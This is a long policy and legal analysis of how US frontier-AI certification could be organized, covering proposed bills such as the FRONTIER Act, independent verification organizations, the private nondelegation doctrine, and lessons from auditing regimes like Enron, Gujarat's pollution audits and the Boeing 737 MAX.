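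The 1993 order creates a record of OIRA's influence by telling agencies to identify the changes that OIRA asked for. But the order covers only general rules, so it would not record an instruction to approve one model. A President can also revoke it, so a statute would be more durable. The Clean Air Act already requires the EPA to put in the public file the drafts it sends to the White House and the written comments it gets back.

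### Who sets the test and who applies it

An office that both writes and grades a test can easily miss its own mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA both jobs and leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise and access to catch errors. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises a related complaint about the classified benchmark.

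The federation wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private laboratories, often at universities, that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The federation gives four examples, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would assess the models, but federal officials with security clearances would still make the decisions, much as agencies do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

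That makes them independent of the companies, but much less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The NSA even sponsors one of the federation's four examples, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a center could catch an honest error, but it would be a weak check on an NSA Director under political pressure. A center with a civilian sponsor would be a better check. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which the non-profit MITRE runs, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues for an AI center at the Commerce Department.

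The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time is the harder constraint because a developer need not give the government more than a few days with a model, and the assessor would have to finish its report early enough for officials to read it. Annual defence spending laws have also long capped the staff time the Pentagon may buy from these centers, so AI testing could displace other work unless Congress raised the cap.

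Having one office set the standard and another test the model wouldn't stop a President from forcing an approval, because the President commands both offices. It would make a political decision easier to see, because the file would contain the first office's standard, the second's report that the model had failed, and an approval that contradicted both.

The July FRONTIER text only partly separates setting assessment methods from carrying out assessments, because the IVOs that do the assessments also propose their own methods. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a useful check if the office has staff who can interpret the results. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Department would do both jobs.

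### Panels, inspectors and whistleblowers

The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but they would only advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking IVO licences and would have no role in decisions about a model. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the general rules for such panels: balanced membership, announced meetings and public papers. Officials may close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, and at a frontier AI certifier this would probably cover the most informative parts. A panel's public advice makes a bad decision embarrassing, but an official can still ignore the advice or change the panel, as Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did in June 2025 by removing all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee.

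Scientific-integrity rules forbid managers to alter or suppress findings for political reasons. In most agencies these rules are only policies, which an administration can rewrite. An executive order of May 2025 withdrew the Biden administration's versions and put political appointees in charge of investigating alleged violations. H.R. 9363, a House bill that would write CAISI into law, does little to change this. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the center would follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable, but its director would decide whether to publish an evaluation and could withhold an alarming result without breaking any rule in the bill. A certifier's statute could instead require the testers' signed report to go into the file unedited.

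Inspectors general can investigate pressure on testers, demand the department's documents and report to Congress. They can't reverse a decision, and the President can remove them. Trump fired about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons the law requires. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, later found the firings unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the President could give notice and fire them again.

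If other checks fail, a tester can still disclose a safety problem. Federal law protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and since 2012 it has expressly protected some disclosures about censorship of technical information. But a tester's complaint of retaliation usually goes to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is no more independent of the President than the certifier would be.

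Employees of the developers may know more than any government tester, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER sponsors dropped the industry-wide whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. Under the July bill, an engineer could still report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing the engineer for it.

### Money and staff

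These safeguards depend on the certifier having competent staff. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have given CAISI a budget that was modest but large for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions and has no section on funding or hiring.

| | Money | Special pay for experts | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | – | – |
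| Great American AI Act draft, June | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029 | Yes, above the normal federal scale | Broader than in the FRONTIER Act |
| H.R. 9363, committee version, June | $20 million a year authorized for 2027–2032 | Up to 15 people | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July | None | None | Registration only, to cover its cost |

An authorization only permits funding, and Congress provides the money through a spending law. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would set up the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

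The FRONTIER Act's silence on funding wouldn't make the office unlawful. The Secretary could assign existing staff to it, and Congress often appropriates money without a separate authorization. But the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license the IVOs, review every incident report from a developer and settle disputes over redactions, all with whatever resources the department could spare.

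The later bills need funding just as much. Neither of the two main changes in the November FRONTIER revision concerned funding. The MONITOR Act's regulator would need staff who can tell a good IVO report from a bad one, and the SAFE AI draft would probably need the most federal staff because its evaluators would work inside the companies.

H.R. 9363 has advanced further than any of them. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Obernolte, its sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on specially paid experts, but withdrew both. Even so, $20 million would double CAISI's current ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports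 that Congress set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

The bill would also guarantee CAISI's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy, which would make the office harder to sideline. But it would give CAISI no power to regulate, and it would bar any government from using information that a company shares with CAISI to regulate the company's related activities. If Congress passed this bill alongside a licensing law, a developer could argue that the certifier had to ignore whatever CAISI learned in a voluntary test, so Congress would need to say which law prevails.

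The special rate in H.R. 9363 would only partly solve the pay problem. It could go as high as the Vice President's official salary, a little under $300,000 a year, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. A federally funded research center has more freedom over pay, which is another point in favour of the federation's proposal. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

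A President and Congress can also weaken the office through its annual budget, without firing anyone. The current stopgap spending law expires on December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that science agencies' money can still be delayed or redirected. Fees on developers would be a steadier source of money. If the five or so largest split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay about $20 million a year, or at most about 0.6 percent of the average yearly AI spending that puts a company in the bill's "very large" tier. But the office could come to depend on the companies it judges.

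Congress could also give the certifier permanent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote by Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But the bureau's director has to request the money. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

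## When private auditors may lawfully exercise public power

A certifier short of money and staff can let private examiners do much of the work. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest developers, and the MONITOR Act would also rely on IVOs. But two legal rules limit how much of a decision the government can hand over to them.

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may assist a public agency, but Congress may not let them exercise government power free of the agency's control. Congress can't waive the doctrine, which courts trace partly to Article I, like the limit on delegating to agencies, and partly to due process, because it is unfair to put a company under its competitors' authority.

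The other rule limits agencies. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the FCC had let state utility commissions decide where established telephone companies must share parts of their networks with rivals. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency may normally pass decisions down to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorized it. The agency may still ask outsiders for facts and advice.

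Suppose a future statute lets the Secretary of Commerce block dangerous models and doesn't mention private assessors. The Secretary could rely on an outside laboratory's finding that a model gives competent help with a pathogen, but could not treat that finding as final. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it expressly provides for IVOs, so only the constitutional rule could invalidate its scheme.

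### Coal producers, railways and the telephone fund

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry regulate the rest. If the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, their agreement bound every producer that had accepted the industry's code. A heavy tax pushed companies to accept the code. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they regulated.

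Congress tried again in 1937, this time giving a public body the final decision. Boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

Litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, also made neutrality a concern. Amtrak's trains run mostly on tracks that freight companies own. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together, and let an arbitrator settle any disagreement. The D.C. Circuit struck this down in 2013 because it considered Amtrak a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) because the government controls Amtrak. The D.C. Circuit then ruled against the law again, on the ground that the law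 let a self-interested company regulate its competitors. In 2018 the court preserved the rest of the law by removing the arbitrator, which meant that no standard could take effect without the Railroad Administration's agreement.

The Supreme Court most recently ruled on delegation to private parties in part of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private non-profit administers the telephone subsidy fund. Every quarter it estimates what the subsidies will cost and what the carriers will earn, and the rate carriers must pay into the fund follows almost mechanically from those figures. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures stand. The challengers argued that this put the non-profit in control. The Court held that the FCC remained in control because it appoints the board, forbids the non-profit to make policy, and can change the figures before they bind anyone. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson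 joined the majority but wrote separately to doubt that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as an independent rule.

The ruling helps any certifier that wants private assistance, and it suggests that a private finding could lawfully take effect unless an official objects within a fixed time. But estimating telephone revenue is a much narrower job than judging whether a model is too dangerous, and the Under Secretary wouldn't appoint an IVO's directors.

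### Racehorses and stockbrokers

Private bodies that investigate and punish raise a harder problem than those that estimate. It has arisen in two disputes, one over horse doping and one over a stockbroker.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private non-profit that writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety under a 2020 statute, supervised by the FTC. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the scheme unconstitutional because the FTC could reject a rule only for being inconsistent with the statute and could not change one it thought unwise. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to add to, modify or cancel the Authority's rules.

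In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that Congress had fixed the rule-writing problem by giving the FTC more power over the Authority's rules, but it still objected to the Authority's enforcement powers. In its view, the Authority decided whom to investigate, issued subpoenas, searched premises and imposed fines, while the FTC could step in only when a punished trainer or owner asked for review. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended statute. They reasoned that the FTC's new power over the rules also let it control enforcement, for example by requiring the Authority to get permission before it acted.

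The Supreme Court vacated all three rulings in June 2025 and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. The rulings no longer bind anyone, but the opinions contain the fullest judicial debate about private enforcement. *Consumers' Research*, the telephone case, doesn't settle that debate because nobody in it challenged a punishment.

Almost every American brokerage must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA began expedited proceedings to expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, for allegedly breaking an earlier disciplinary order. Expulsion would have taken effect at once and probably put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held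 that Alpine would probably win its challenge to expulsion without prior SEC review. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, but it let the expulsion hearing go ahead. Alpine sought broader relief from the Supreme Court, which declined to hear its appeal in June 2025.

A lawyer assessing a private certifier under these cases would therefore ask whether the public agency approves the rules the certifier applies, whether the agency can review and reverse the certifier's decisions, and whether those decisions take effect before the agency has had a real chance to review them. The lawyer would also check whether the certifier competes with the companies it judges.

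### What an IVO could do under the July text

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, gives IVOs several jobs, and the government's control varies between them.

| The IVO's job | What the government decides | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test methods | The Under Secretary must find every element of the IVO's plan adequate before licensing it | Hire a licensed IVO |
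| Demanding records, staff time and access to systems | Nothing in advance; a federal or state attorney general must sue to punish a refusal | Comply in good time, or risk penalties of up to $1 million a day |
| Reporting at least every six months | Regulations may govern the timing, and the Under Secretary can order extra reports | Reply to the IVO within 14 days, then publish a redacted copy and report to the Under Secretary within 30 |
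| Recommending corrective actions | The Under Secretary must write rules on when correction is mandatory | Describe what it has done or will do |
| Referring an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | The Secretary alone decides whether to issue an emergency order | Nothing, unless the Secretary issues one |

The referral is the easiest part to defend. Its only legal effect is to submit a question to a public official, who must make a written finding before issuing a final order. The Secretary can also act without a referral, so a lenient IVO can't block an order.

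Licensing is nearly as safe. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, which addresses the concern about neutrality in the coal and Amtrak cases. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if its methods become obsolete. But methods for testing AI change quickly, and applicants only have to propose a way of keeping their benchmarks up to date. The bill doesn't expressly require the Under Secretary to approve each new benchmark, so after two years an IVO could be applying tests that no official has examined.

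An IVO comes closest to giving orders when it demands access. No official checks a request beforehand, and the bill's section on IVOs gives the developer no way to ask the Under Secretary to narrow it. But the IVO can't impose the penalty itself. An attorney general would have to sue, and a court would decide whether the material was reasonably necessary for the assessment. An IVO is therefore weaker than the horseracing Authority, which imposed its own fines. Even so, a developer whose possible penalty grows by $1 million a day may prefer to hand over the documents rather than contest the request in court. Allowing a quick appeal to the Under Secretary would remove most of this objection.

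Whether corrective actions bind developers depends on a rule that nobody has written yet. The bill doesn't require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no such duty. But the bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", and applicants must submit their procedure for "prescribing" such action, which sounds like more than advice. A rule that made every recommendation binding automatically would let a private firm decide what a company must change about its product. If recommendations became binding only after the Under Secretary adopted them, the scheme would resemble the coal commission that the Court approved in 1940.

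A developer's strongest argument against the bill's July text is that it leaves "anticipated benefits" undefined, so an IVO could choose which benefits to count. An agency could make that choice under its ordinary discretion, but a private firm would be settling a question of policy, which the FCC forbade its private administrator to do. The Under Secretary could answer this argument by issuing a rule on how to count benefits.

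The July scheme would probably survive a constitutional challenge, mainly because an IVO's adverse report stops nothing by itself. The same seems true of the November revision. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19 and said that the full text would follow. *Transformer* described a possible government block on a model as part of the revised scheme. If an official must decide whether to block the model, the constitutional position barely changes. The scheme's constitutionality is much more doubtful if an IVO's finding triggers the block automatically.

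### Giving the auditor more power

Take a model that gives competent help with a pathogen, and suppose that its developer's IVO reports, correctly, that the safeguards don't work.

Congress might add a rule that a very large developer may not release a model until its IVO has approved it. A report withholding approval would then block the release immediately, even though the Under Secretary had approved only the IVO's methods. A government lawyer could argue that Congress itself had banned unapproved releases and that the IVO had merely declined to lift the ban. But Congress also forbids most brokers to trade unless they belong to FINRA, and the D.C. Circuit still treated expulsion from FINRA as an exercise of government power.

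So the validity of this rule would depend mostly on how fast the developer could get a public decision. If the Under Secretary had to decide an appeal within ten days, the developer would lose some sales, a much smaller harm than the closure Alpine faced. If appeals took a year, the model would be out of date by the time the developer won, and the private decision would be final in practice. The safest version would give the adverse report no effect until the Under Secretary had confirmed it, perhaps with silence for 14 days counting as confirmation, as in the telephone fund. But an understaffed office would probably stay silent every time, and a court might eventually notice the lack of review. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so its validity on this point depends on whether the new regulator or the IVO gives that approval.

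Congress might instead let each IVO write the safety standard without regulating release itself. Developers would have to meet whatever level of safety their IVO published, and no official would approve it. This is very close to the delegation in *Carter Coal*. An IVO does not compete with the company it regulates, but that helps only with the due process objection. Giving the Under Secretary only a veto over inconsistent standards might not be enough if other courts followed the Fifth Circuit's 2022 reasoning about the FTC. Power to rewrite the standards would very probably be enough, because no appeals court in the horseracing cases objected to the private rule-writing once the FTC could rewrite the rules.

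The weakest scheme would be one with no appeal to an agency. If the IVO could order the developer to add a safeguard, and the developer's only remedy were a lawsuit, no public official would have made the decision. Judicial review wouldn't fix that, because a court would decide only whether the order was lawful and could uphold a bad one. The aviation statute has a simple fix. It lets the Federal Aviation Administration delegate certification work to private people, but anyone affected by their decisions can ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency can also reconsider on its own initiative.

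An IVO's power to block a release is defensible if the government wrote the standard and can overrule the IVO quickly. If neither is true, it's hard to see how a court that accepts the doctrine could uphold the scheme.

### The auditor as the developer's own contractor

Defenders of the IVO model can also argue that the doctrine doesn't apply, because an IVO is a contractor that the developer picks. Federal law already makes public companies hire accountants to audit their books, and a company that can't get a clean audit will struggle to sell shares to the public. Hardly anyone thinks an accounting firm exercises government power when it refuses to sign. In *Carter Coal*, the majority imposed its terms on producers that had never agreed to them, whereas an IVO judges only its own client.

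*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) gives this argument some support. Patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, complained that nursing homes had moved them to cheaper care without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that the homes were not acting for the state, although the state regulated and paid them and cut a patient's benefits after the move. The decisions to move patients rested on the medical judgement of private parties, who followed professional standards that the state had not set. The July text similarly requires an IVO to use its "professional judgment" about how often to report.

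One reply is that the developer's consent means little, because the law requires a very large developer to hire from a government-controlled list that may have two or three names on it. Another is that *Blum* depended on who set the standard, and here Congress and the Under Secretary would set much of it and license the IVO specifically to apply it. The legal effects also matter more than the contract, since a developer that ignores its IVO's request for documents risks a federal penalty, while an accountant's client risks losing its investors' confidence.

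The argument from choice is therefore fairly good for the July text, where the IVO mostly gives opinions, but it weakens as those opinions acquire legal force. It would be strongest in a market with many IVOs, where a developer that got an adverse report could go to another firm. But that freedom would also make the scheme least useful, because a developer that can shop around for a favourable opinion is hardly being tested. How developers choose and pay their auditors matters for safety at least as much as for the Constitution.

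### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the IVO regime predates the current bills. In a 2019 paper on regulatory markets for AI safety, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed that governments make AI companies buy regulation from private firms. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show they would achieve those outcomes. Each company would pick a regulator and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcomes, and the government would supervise the regulators instead of the companies.

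Officials would only need to know whether the private regulators' clients were causing harm, which is often easier than knowing how to test a frontier model. In England and Wales, a public board similarly oversees the separate bodies that regulate solicitors and barristers.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, has turned this into a model for legislation. It praises the FRONTIER Act for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard without fixing a testing method in the statute. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensing assessors to writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practice will change. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions a Virginia law that imposes no duties but directs officials to study whether an IVO system would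 work.

Clark and Hadfield's original proposal gives private firms more power than the FRONTIER Act does. Private regulators would write rules that their clients had to follow, and in the United States an agency would need the power to change those rules and overrule decisions made under them. That public control reduces some of the flexibility the market was meant to provide. If an official must approve every new test, the private regulator has to wait for that approval before using it.

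The most common criticism is that competition will reward lenient regulators, because the companies they regulate are also their customers. Clark and Hadfield recognized this danger and proposed that the government monitor outcomes and withdraw licences. That works for something like car crashes, which happen often enough to reveal which regulators are careless, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose one IVO approves five models that each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and a more careful IVO approves five with a one in 10,000 chance. The government would wait about 200 years on average for the first IVO's models to cause a disaster and about 2,000 years for the second's, so it could not tell the two apart by their records.

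The July text partly addresses this criticism by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a licence when a model's safeguards prove inadequate, even if no disaster has followed. An ad hoc assessment that fails to reproduce an IVO's findings could provide the evidence. But the Under Secretary's staff must then be able to judge the safeguards, and avoiding that need was the main attraction of a regulatory market.

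With perhaps five developers to serve, the market may support only a couple of IVOs. Revoking one licence could then leave the remaining firm with more work than it can do, which would make the Under Secretary reluctant to revoke.

Another complaint is that the model gives the government too few ways to act on what it learns. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the June discussion draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. The July bill added the Secretary's emergency power, but Fathom itself has asked Congress for further tools that would push companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The constitutional cases are a reason for Congress to give those tools to officials and leave the IVOs to find the gaps.

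## How auditors are chosen and paid, and what other industries show

An IVO will find gaps only if it has a good reason to look for them. Under the July FRONTIER text in the U.S. House of Representatives, each very large developer picks and pays its own IVO. Suppose an IVO is testing the model that gives competent help with a pathogen, and on the third day a tester gets one alarming answer. Two more weeks of work would show whether it was a fluke, but the developer wants to launch on Monday and the IVO's contract comes up for renewal in the spring. The tester can write "inconclusive" and stop there without lying.

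The small market makes this worse. If two IVOs split five developers, an IVO that lost one client would lose a third or half of this work.

Accountants have faced the same conflict for a century. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them, auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years. A separate securities rule requires a company that changes auditors to tell investors within days and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor.

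The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors re-examine a selection of audits. In 2024 they found serious deficiencies in about 39 percent of the audits they reviewed. They choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still high for a profession with settled standards and twenty years of reform.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made when decisions are made. An IVO may report only every six months, so if a developer writes down its reasons for a release after the fact, the IVO will be checking a reconstruction.

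### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives changes their reports comes from the state of Gujarat in western India. Gujarat required polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under different rules.

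For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants (the "back-checks"). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

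Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down whatever number would pass. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly on the plants under the new rules, so the change came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

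The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's practice of punishing extreme violations severely and mostly ignoring small ones. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for its regular audit programme in 2015.

Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, but it would do little for AI if there were only five developers and two IVOs. An IVO also needs months to learn how a company's systems work, so reassigning IVOs every year would waste much of that effort. The government could keep the useful part, which is that the developer can't choose or drop its examiner, by assigning an IVO for a fixed term of, say, three years. Central payment would be easy to copy.

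Back-checks are harder for AI models than for chimneys. A chimney has one true reading on a given day, and a second team can measure it. If an IVO reports that a model can't help with a pathogen and a second team gets it to help, the IVO was wrong. But if the second team also fails, both may have missed the right way to ask. Back-checks would therefore be much better at catching lazy IVOs than at confirming that good ones were right.

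The experiment also made all its changes at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Without a trial that separates them, I can only guess, but the back-checks probably mattered a great deal, because a flat fee alone gives an auditor no financial reason to do the work.

### Boeing's own examiners

The FAA has gone further than the FRONTIER Act would by letting manufacturers' own employees make findings on its behalf. Boeing has run a unit of such employees since 2009, and Boeing managers appointed its members and set their pay. The arrangement was lawful because the FAA kept the power to take back any decision.

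The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers did not know. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. That month, Boeing's certification unit was surveyed, and the House transportation committee later reported that 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

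The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but made the FAA approve each member of these units, set penalties for companies that interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had improved its structure but could still retaliate against unit members through salaries and furlough rankings.

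An IVO's staff would not work for the developer, which removes the worst of this problem, though the information problem would remain. The FAA could have overruled Boeing on MCAS at any time, but its engineers did not know there was a reason to.

### Breast implants with a European certificate

Makers of medical devices in the European Union hire private "notified bodies" to certify their higher-risk products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which approved its quality system. PIP was filling many of its breast implants with a cheap, unapproved gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants, and it announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women had received PIP's implants.

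The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. Whether they owed patients compensation depended on national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the notified body TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The EU replaced the rules with a regulation that took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and manufacturers can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. Manufacturers must also disclose any earlier application that a body refused or that they withdrew before a decision, which makes it easier to detect shopping for a lenient certifier.

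But authorities also made every notified body qualify again, and only about 20 had done so when the regulation took effect. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because it feared shortages. An AI law that sets strict requirements for IVOs could face the same problem, with far fewer candidates.

### Radio laboratories and foreign owners

Most devices that emit radio waves need authorization from the FCC before anyone can sell them in the United States. Private laboratories test the devices and private certification bodies issue most of the approvals. The manufacturer pays for both. The certification bodies must retest a sample of products already on sale, and the FCC can cancel an approval.

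The FCC has recently worried about who owns the laboratories. It estimated that laboratories in China test about 75 percent of all electronics. In May 2025 it barred laboratories and certification bodies controlled by companies or governments that it considers security threats, and made the rest disclose anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. That September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories. The new rule is based on ownership, so the FCC did not have to show that any of them had falsified a test.

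The FRONTIER Act would require a privately held large developer to name every owner with at least 5 percent when it registers. For IVOs, the bill calls for rules on reporting "funding sources and revenue generation" but does not mention owners. Ownership may matter more than fees in AI, because the same cloud companies and venture funds could easily hold stakes in both a developer and the firm that examines it.

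### OSHA's laboratories

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, requires that private laboratories approve much of the electrical equipment used in American workplaces. It recognizes about 20 laboratories, and each manufacturer chooses and pays the one that tests its products. OSHA originally accepted only two, and opened the programme to others in 1988 after a smaller rival sued. Each laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests. OSHA recognizes it for particular standards, usually for five years, and audits it during that time. The laboratories also inspect the factories that use their marks.

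This programme has had no scandal comparable to PIP or the 737 MAX, even though the manufacturer pays. The standards are detailed and old, so two laboratories testing the same circuit breaker should agree. A bad circuit breaker also tends to fail soon and visibly, and a laboratory with thousands of clients does not depend on any one of them. Frontier AI does not yet have any of these advantages.

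| Scheme | Who picks and pays the examiner | Who checks the examiner's work |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment, central pool | Independent agency, on a random sample |
| FAA, before 2020 | Boeing, using its own staff | FAA, on the parts it kept |
| EU medical devices | The manufacturer | National authorities |
| FCC | The manufacturer | Certification bodies retest a sample; FCC can cancel |
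| OSHA | The manufacturer | OSHA audits the laboratories |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer | Under Secretary may order another assessment |

### What the IVO rules would fix

The July text sets strict rules for the annual auditor, who checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The bill has no equivalent provision for IVOs, though their job is harder and more contentious. It leaves their conflicts of interest to rules that the Under Secretary must write, including a requirement that IVOs audit their own staff and leaders. Congress could extend the ban on payments that depend on the result to IVOs.

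A ban on conditional fees still wouldn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO it found too strict. Securities rules make companies explain a change of accountant, but the bill does not make developers explain a change of IVO. Published accounts of the November revision mention no change to who picks or pays the IVO. Congress would have to provide for a central pool if it wanted one, because the July text lets the Under Secretary charge developers only for the cost of registration.

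The revocation rule is better designed. An IVO whose verified model falls short on safety can keep its licence only if it had reported the weakness, had recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. Reporting a problem therefore protects the IVO's own licence, which counters the incentive to please its client. But the rule works only if somebody discovers that the model fell short, and a developer with a lenient IVO has no reason to complain.

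The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment could supply the back-checks, but as written, it would let the Under Secretary send the same IVO to check its own findings. Ordering a different IVO to repeat a random selection of tests each year would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat.

The Government Accountability Office's annual report will help less. It must cover the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence, but it doesn't have to assess whether their findings were right. The first report is due a year after enactment, when there may be hardly any IVOs to study.

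Fathom, which champions the IVO model, takes no donations from companies, including frontier developers. Some developers also support the model. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top executive had endorsed the plan for third-party reviews. A careful company has good reason to want its rivals examined, so this support doesn't prove that the scheme is weak. But Congress should not expect developers to lobby to give up choosing their own examiners.

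### Immunity from suit

Enron's investors could sue the accountants who approved its books. Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by reference to a 2005 law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so obvious and great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules would not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

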